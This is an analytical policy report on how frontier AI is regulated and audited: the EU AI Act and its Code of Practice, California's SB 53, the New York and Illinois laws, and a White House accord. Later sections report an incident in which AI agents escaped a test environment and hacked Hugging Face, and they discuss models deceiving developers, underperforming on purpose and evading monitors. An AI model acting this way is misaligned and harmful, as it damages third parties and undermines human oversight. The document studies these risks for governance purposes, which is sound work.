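Counting miles is a slow way to show that cars are safe. Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. By the calculation used earlier for AI safeguards, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, and it would have changed the software many times along the way.

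In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and no federal standard covers how well the software drives. NHTSA relies on its power to investigate defects and seek recalls. Since June 2021, an order has also required companies to report crashes, and under the version in force from June 2025 they must report the most serious ones within five days. These reports can alert the agency to a fault, but they do not include how many miles each fleet drove, so they alone cannot show which company is safest.

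The system depends on honest reporting. In October 2023 a vehicle in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later paid a $1.5 million penalty. The agency can also act on information from other sources. In December 2025 Cruise's competitor Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars after some had passed stopped school buses in Texas and Georgia. NHTSA was already investigating those incidents before the recall.

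In January 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft global regulation and sent it to its parent forum, which was due to vote in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer must make a safety case showing that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Auditors examine the company's safety management, testers try the car on tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer keeps reporting on its performance after sale. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the US House in early 2026, would also require safety cases.

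NHTSA would have trouble adopting that approach as an ordinary safety standard, because two competent reviewers can disagree about the same safety case, and under *Chrysler* compliance cannot depend on opinion. Crash reports avoid this problem because they set no pass mark, but the regulator learns nothing from them until people are hurt or nearly hurt. That is easier to accept for cars, whose minor crashes can reveal a fault before it kills someone, than for an AI model whose first serious failure might be a catastrophe.

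## The EU AI Act: binding duties with unfinished standards

In *Chrysler*, a court sent a car safety rule back because the government had not finished the dummy its test depended on. EU lawmakers had a similar problem with the AI Act, and in July 2026 they postponed many of its duties because the standards were late. They kept the duties on frontier models, although those duties had no formal standard either.

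Since 1985 the EU has regulated many products under the New Approach, which the European Ombudsman outlined in an inquiry into AI standards. The law sets "essential requirements" in general terms, and recognised standards bodies write the technical detail in harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a standard gives a "presumption of conformity" once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. Authorities must then assume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers, unless they have evidence that the company doesn't. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but then it must prove compliance itself.

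The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses this method for "high-risk" AI systems. Some are stand-alone systems for sensitive decisions, such as choosing job applicants or assessing credit. Others are safety components in products that already need outside certification, such as medical devices. Articles 9 to 15 set the main requirements, which range from risk management to human oversight. A high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, for example, but lawmakers left it to the standards to specify how accurate a tool that screens CVs has to be and how its maker should measure that.

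### How the standards fell behind

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, with delivery due in April 2025. Parliament and the national governments were still negotiating the Act, so the standards bodies' committee had to start work without a final text. In 2025 the Commission drew up a new request to match the adopted law.

Normally, the national members of CEN and CENELEC comment on a draft standard in an "enquiry" and later hold a formal vote on the revised text. By October 2025, work on the AI standards was so late that the two bodies decided to let a standard skip the vote if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called the change exceptional and temporary. Comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version, so companies may have to follow a first edition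 whose faults the members have already pointed out.

The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It covers an AI provider's quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. That was about three years and five months after the first request, well under the six-year average for European standards. But EN 18286 was probably the easiest of the set to write, because it covers a company's procedures rather than how accurate or secure a particular system must be.

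Other important standards were still drafts. The committee sent its drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging (automatic record-keeping) to national members in May 2026. The cybersecurity draft reached this stage more than eight months late, and publication is planned for January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282*. The logging draft was more than 15 months late, with publication planned for May 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, listed 18 published documents from the AI committee in 2026 and 35 in development. The published documents include background reports and one on the skills a professional AI ethicist should have.

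### The Digital Omnibus

Most of the duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect six days earlier and delayed the duties on stand-alone systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also delayed those on AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

An earlier version would have tied the law's start dates to the standards. According to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties on stand-alone systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and the duties on products after 12 months. The 2027 and 2028 dates were the latest possible start dates. That version would have let the law start sooner if the standards arrived sooner, but companies could not have planned for a fixed date. Under the final text, the duties start even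 if the standards are late again. If the logging standard comes out on schedule and the Commission takes as long to cite it as it took for EN 18286, companies will have only about three months to adopt it before the duties start.

The lawmakers explained in the law's preamble that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected because the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for certifying systems were all late. They argued that keeping the original date could have raised costs significantly, and that without standards and guidance, countries might apply the same rules differently. A company might also have built a testing process in 2026 and then had to rebuild it when the standard appeared.

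These reasons for the delay are stronger for some systems than for others. Standards were never compulsory, so companies could have met the requirements in another way. The shortage of certifiers is a better reason, because a company that needs an outside certificate cannot get one without a certifier. But among the stand-alone systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can need an outside certificate. Companies that make hiring and credit tools assess their own products. For those tools, the main reason for the delay is the missing standards, and job applicants and borrowers have to wait another 16 months for protection.

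Each month of delay also adds systems that may never have to comply, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a company has sold even one unit by then, it can go on selling identical ones. The main exception is for systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

Companies send experts to the committees that write the standards, and these companies have less reason to hurry if a late standard postpones the law. The fixed dates help only if companies believe that lawmakers will not move the dates again.

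### The Commission's power to write its own rules

The Commission could have considered writing the missing detail itself instead of a delay. *Article 41* of the AI Act allows it to issue "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. It must consult an advisory forum and put the draft to a committee of national representatives. A company that follows the specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as it would from a harmonised standard, while any other company must show that its own solution is at least as good. The Commission must repeal the specifications once it cites a standard on the same subject.

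The Commission can use this power only if it does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period, so a committee that is late but still making progress may prevent its use. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls the specifications an "exceptional fall back solution". MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reported that the Commission had no plans to use them. A practical objection is that officials would need much the same expertise as the committee to write a text that might last only a year or two. But even the FDA's minimal definition of a drug trial gave companies something definite to follow.

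### A separate route for frontier models

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on frontier models, and the National Law Review warned companies not to treat it as a broad pause. The Act calls these models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and it presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 1047.

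Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. Developers must also test the models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, when most of the relevant tests had no agreed protocols. Lofgren's objection to SB 1047 fits this wording better than the final bill, which only required developers to consider outside guidance.

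Lawmakers had anticipated the gap and let developers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of its safety chapter, and they finished in nine months. In legal terms, a code is weaker than a standard:

| What the developer follows | Who writes it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity |
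| Common specification | The Commission | Presumption of conformity |
| Code of practice | Independent experts appointed by the Commission | The developer may use it to demonstrate compliance, but gets no presumption |
| Its own method | The developer | The developer must show the Commission that the method is adequate |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that follows it therefore has less certainty than an aircraft manufacturer that uses an accepted means of compliance.

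Under the Code, a developer must address at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. For each, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, decides which tiers are acceptable and adds a safety margin. It can release a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Before release, it must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's output from each relevant test, so that officials can check more than the score.

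The developer therefore still sets its own threshold. It may also estimate the risk in words such as "moderate", so it can follow the Code without providing the numbers that Stelling and colleagues found missing from safety frameworks. METR (2025) released a sample framework, based on the Code, that any company can adapt.

### What the Code requires of an evaluation

The Code sets three criteria for a full evaluation. Internal validity means that the result is accurate under the conditions of the test. A developer can show this with a large enough sample, repeated runs, a close reading of the model's output and measures to keep test questions out of the training data. External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to what the model would do outside the test. It is close to construct validity, which means that a test measures what it claims to. A developer can support external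 validity by documenting how the test differs from real use. Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A developer can have an outside team repeat the test, or give the AI Office the materials to do so.

Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 with human users predates the Code but shows how much these criteria leave open. An assessor could reasonably say that groups of eight to ten people were too small for internal validity, and that their written plans were too far from a real attack for external validity. But the Code sets no minimum sample and no limit on how unrealistic a test may be, so Anthropic could reply that it had disclosed both weaknesses. The FDA's definition of a drug trial left a similar gap.

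The Code is more concrete about elicitation. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a dangerous ability as the people who might misuse the model. If those people could retrain the model to stop refusing requests, testing only the version that refuses would not meet the requirement. Testers must also give the model the kind of tools it will have in normal use, and reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. The Code gives 20 working days as an appropriate period for most evaluations.

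Developers must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model and give them adequate access, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. One of the two exemptions applies to a developer that searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

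The other exemption is for a model that is no more dangerous than an older one. The older model must have been through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code. The developer has to show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. This is too easy to show on a saturated benchmark, where the older model already scores near the maximum. The developer must also have no other reason to think that the risk has grown, but whether it finds one depends partly on how hard it searches.

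People outside the Commission now also use the Code to assess developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers, three of them Chinese, with the Code's requirement for outside evaluators. The institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) does the same for elicitation.

### "State of the art" as a moving reference

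Developers that follow the Code must use methods that are at least "state of the art" for testing, elicitation and risk modelling. The Code does not list these methods. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond "best practice", and "best practice" as whatever developers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk.

Suppose every large developer tests hacking ability by giving a model ten attempts at each task. A university team then publishes a technique that reveals far more successes at the same cost, and other laboratories reproduce its results. The legal requirement has arguably become stricter, even though nobody has amended the Code. A committee revising a standard might have needed years to make the same change.

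However, a developer may not know what the requirement is. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to decide which methods qualify or how to settle competing claims. A company might learn that its tests were out of date only when the AI Office objected to them. The first version of SB 1047 had a similar problem with industry best practice. The Code does at least require developers to record why they chose a method, so officials can judge the reasoning as well as the result.

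Eder and colleagues argue that the wider community of experts, not developers alone, should determine the state of the art. Otherwise companies could keep the requirement low by not adopting better methods. The court in the *T.J. Hooper* case rejected a similar excuse from tug companies that had not fitted radios. The memo proposes three criteria: a method should be technically feasible, its burden should be proportionate to the risk, and outsiders should be able to check the claims made for it.

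The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the same memo, recommends that the AI Office keep a register of methods that currently qualify as state of the art. This would make it much clearer to developers what they have to do. But officials would have to update the register constantly, because otherwise a developer could cite an outdated entry to defend a weak test.

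### Signatories and enforcement

Signing the Code is voluntary. By August 2025 the signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

A developer that refuses to sign the Code must still obey Article 55 and satisfy the Commission in some other way. Officials would probably compare its methods with the Code anyway, since they have no other text as detailed. Refusing gives the developer more freedom over how it tests, but probably doesn't save it much work.

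The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

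Officials can easily establish that a developer did not send its report before release, looked for outside evaluators too late, or missed the Code's five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Proving that a company's elicitation fell short of the state of the art is much harder, because the company can produce experts who disagree. The FDA had the same difficulty with the vaguer parts of its rule on drug trials. The AI Office's strongest cases are therefore likely to concern procedure.

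The AI Office needs expert staff to judge the harder cases. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They had written the chapter assuming it would cover only about 5 to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. The Omnibus now entitles the AI Office to adequate resources, but staff numbers still depend on later decisions in the normal budget process.

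The Act allows a harmonised standard to take over from the Code but sets no date for one. The 2023 and 2025 requests to CEN and CENELEC concerned high-risk systems. The Commission would also have to request a standard for frontier models before it could write common specifications for them. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter recommended reviewing it about every two years. At the average European pace, a standard requested in December 2026 would be ready for companies to use in about December 2032.

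## California, New York and Illinois: companies publish their own safety rules

The EU requires developers of frontier models to use standardised test protocols, most of which do not exist. California's Senate Bill 53 avoids that problem by requiring large developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. It names no test, sets no pass mark and does not ban the release of any model. Scott Wiener introduced the bill after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

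### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. It defines a frontier developer as any company that trains such a model (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*). A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight.

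| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | At all times; they must review it yearly, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones must summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators | On releasing a new or substantially modified model |
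| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers; for large ones, this also covers their compliance with their framework | At all times, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |

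Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company that barely counts as large, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. The first penalty under SB 1047 could have reached $10 million or more. The penalty clause covers only large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents. Separate provisions protect employees who work on safety and report a danger or a violation.

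The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, such as setting thresholds, using outside assessors and protecting unreleased models from theft. One of the ten is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The developer only has to describe its approach to standards, although Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law* calls this a duty to show alignment with them. An analysis for the California State Assembly more accurately describes the law as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

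### An answer to Lofgren, at a price

Zoe Lofgren objected that SB 1047 held developers to guidance nobody had written. Under SB 53, a developer can truthfully describe how it uses standards even if hardly any exist. The developer would also struggle to argue that it had no fair notice of a rule it wrote itself. A court only has to decide whether the developer did what it promised, not how much testing is enough.

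Federal guidance can become binding under SB 53, but only for incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal document with equivalent or stricter reporting rules, and a developer may choose to follow it instead of the state's rules. A developer that makes this choice and then departs from the document violates SB 53. The first version of SB 1047 would have bound developers to future guidance without giving them a choice.

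A company can choose weak tests and still comply with these laws. Suppose one developer promises to run a randomised laboratory trial before every release. If it skips the trial once because a competitor is about to launch, it has broken the law. Another developer promises only a multiple-choice biology quiz and treats a model as dangerous if it scores above 99%. This developer complies by running the quiz and publishing a summary of the result. Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to keep promises modest and vague.

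The ban on misleading statements limits this somewhat, because the second developer could not tell the public that its quiz proved the model safe if it knew otherwise. It also has to publish its framework, so outsiders can point out that the quiz is a poor test, but the developer doesn't have to replace it. Stelling and colleagues gave developers' frameworks low scores in 2025, and SB 53 does not require a company to do better. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons in time.

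SB 1047 also let developers choose their tests, but it required them to take reasonable care and banned them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 includes neither rule. In the bill's findings, the legislature expresses a hope that developers will take due care, but the findings are not enforceable.

### Trust but verify

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from the working group that Newsom convened after the veto. In June 2025 the group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), set out principles for regulating frontier models under the motto "trust but verify". It argued that the state should trust companies to design their own safety practices, because they hold most of the technical expertise, but should also require evidence that lets outsiders check their claims. Wiener's office then changed his bill to "more closely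 align" with the recommendations, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*.

The approach responds to what policymakers call the evidence dilemma. If a state acts on thin evidence, its rules may be useless or harmful, but if it waits for better evidence, it may act too late to prevent the damage. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as an attempt to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. That is a reasonable purpose for a first law. The regulators who licensed reactors case by case in the 1950s also had to learn about the risk as they went, but they could refuse a licence in the meantime.

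SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It does not require state officials or outside auditors to test models or inspect developers' records. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, says that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's own assessment that the bill "does a little, not enough".

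### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three laws follow the same template.

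| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| Required tests | None named; developers choose | As in California | As in California |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Required every year |
| Technical standards | Developers describe how they use them | Follows California's template | Follows California's template |

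New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. New York has also set up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls that power broad and notes the department's long experience of regulating cybersecurity. The office could use the power to specify tests, which would tighten the law without new legislation, but it would have to decide which tests are good enough, the question Lofgren raised.

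Illinois is the first state to require audits. Its Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

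The Illinois auditors will check whether a company complied with its own framework. They would catch the developer that skipped its laboratory trial, an omission Californian officials might never hear about, but they would pass the developer with the biology quiz. Auditors of aircraft software also check records, but against objectives that an industry committee wrote, whereas in Illinois each company writes its own.

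### The first year

SB 53 probably changed little about what the largest developers published. The legislature found that the major companies already had public frameworks, though their reporting was uneven. A developer can also meet the transparency duty with the system card it would have written anyway. Nor did the law make the frameworks more precise about tests. Anthropic's 2026 policy, for example, did not specify which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues list the frameworks' level of detail among the choices California still has to make.

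Their report is sympathetic. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, co-led the California working group and now works at Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives incident reports. Even so, they conclude that California needs stronger evaluation and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The public does not know how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027.

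In the best-known incident of the year, which OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026, one of its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply and that Wiener called this a mistake.

The gap comes from SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone is killed or injured. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and the developer was not running a test designed to provoke it. Developers can therefore keep many of the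 most useful warnings to themselves. For example, they may not have to report that a model broke into another company's servers. The federal order on driverless cars works better in this respect, because regulators can learn from crashes in which nobody dies.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September. On 16 November, Bonta sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance, not for violating SB 53. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over two and a half days, and that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had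 lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000, a fifth of the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. His other requests could hurt OpenAI more. He wants a court order changing how the company works, and he wants it to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

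That month, advocacy groups including Public Citizen sued five developers under the same unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that companies were investigating thousands of cases in which models acted without human intervention. The groups could not have sought penalties under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can. In both cases the plaintiffs used a general law, much as American product safety officials recalled unprotected hair dryers before they had a specific rule.

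### Too weak, or still too early

Much of the case that SB 53 is too weak predates the Hugging Face attack. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers had traded away safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. After the attack, OpenAI itself asked for a stronger law that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A developer that already does this loses little by asking for it, but the proposal would address one of the weaknesses the attack exposed.

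In September 2026 Newsom also ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws, and published its recommendations on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, rather than companies, would set baseline standards, and that developers would need independent testing throughout training and release. The state could also order a model shut down in an emergency. These are proposals, but California has already enacted two supporting laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors.

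The proposed baseline would fix the main weakness of SB 53, which is that developers choose their own tests. But California would then have to write the standards or find someone who could, a problem SB 53 avoided.

Opponents of state regulation now talk more about conflicting laws than about the lack of standardised tests. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that resembled SB 53, with a similar threshold and the same 15-day reporting deadline. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the state Senate. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI adoption.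 The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is of little use for judging three laws that apply to a few very large developers and are largely consistent with each other.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This supports Lofgren's point about detailed tests but not her conclusion that the state should wait. But disclosure rules can also go out of date. If developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53 will not cover those models. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

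### Federal bills that would replace the state laws

By early December 2026 Congress had not overridden any of the three laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

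In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the three states' approach into federal law and then stop states from adding to it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI called this "reverse federalism". Developers would have one set of rules, but states could no longer fix gaps such as the one the Hugging Face attack revealed.

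The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It covers developers training models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of all three state laws.

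Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

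The revised version would require someone to decide which state laws are stronger. New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, while Illinois requires audits. Neither state sets a minimum for how well a developer must test its models, so a court comparing their laws with a federal law could count the duties in each but would have no common measure of how much safety they provide.

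## The White House accord: outside audits without an audit standard

Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December 2026, so the main federal arrangement for frontier AI was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

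### Four layers of control

Each company promised to set up four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work;
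4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's text. The auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", which in practice means as the company intended. Suppose a company uses monitoring software to flag agents that try to leave their test environment, and it considers catching half of the attempts acceptable. If the software catches half, it is operating as intended. The auditor could object that half is too few, but nothing in the accord would support the objection. Illinois's audits will have the same weakness.

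### Auditors first, standards second

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when members of Trump's AI task force met the companies. CNA (2026) reported the deadlines that the White House announced:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
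| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they might audit against. The board committees may also have to review compliance on or before the day the standards are due. And the White House's phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company could write its own.

Hiring an auditor early can be reasonable. A new auditor needs time to learn how a company works, and may notice gaps in the controls before the company settles its rules. But an auditor that helps a company write its standards will later have to judge advice it gave. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend strictly separating auditing from consulting.

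The accord names some hazards and calls for a tester, two of the six parts of a working safety standard. It does not specify a quantity to measure, a test method or a threshold. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also names no common auditor. The companies did not agree on how much an auditor may see or how long the work should take. Under the four commitments, the auditor reports to the board, and the companies do not promise to publish anything.

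The accord also sets no penalties. A company that lied about its audits might be liable under general consumer law or California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but one that openly withdrew from the accord would probably face only embarrassment. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

The companies promised to write standards together, but Crowell & Moring warn that their meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Customers have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow development. Recognised standards bodies reduce this risk by publishing their procedures and admitting members with different interests. Six competitors meeting on their own lack these safeguards, so their lawyers may advise them to agree on as little as possible.

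### What an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders use confidential information to verify a developer's claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. They propose four assurance levels to indicate how far readers can rely on the result.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
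| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; deeper access to the main systems, samples of training logs, records of decisions and interviews with staff | Careless practice; test results picked because they look good | Problems in whatever they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
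| 3, high | Several years; all models, training data and relevant internal messages | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring tools themselves |
| 4, very high | Continuous; also records that nobody can alter unnoticed, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

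At level 1, auditors of the company with the monitoring software would read its description of the software, ask a few key staff about it and probe one system from outside. At level 2, they could repeat some of the company's own tests and compare its records of past incidents with its official procedure. At level 3, they could follow the monitoring as it happened and read engineers' messages to each other about it.

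The lower levels also leave a problem of coverage. A developer runs many models at once, including internal versions with fewer safeguards than the public product. Suppose it has 40 systems, two of which have faulty controls, and the auditors examine five chosen at random. The chance that they miss both faulty systems is

(35 × 34) / (40 × 39) ≈ 0.76

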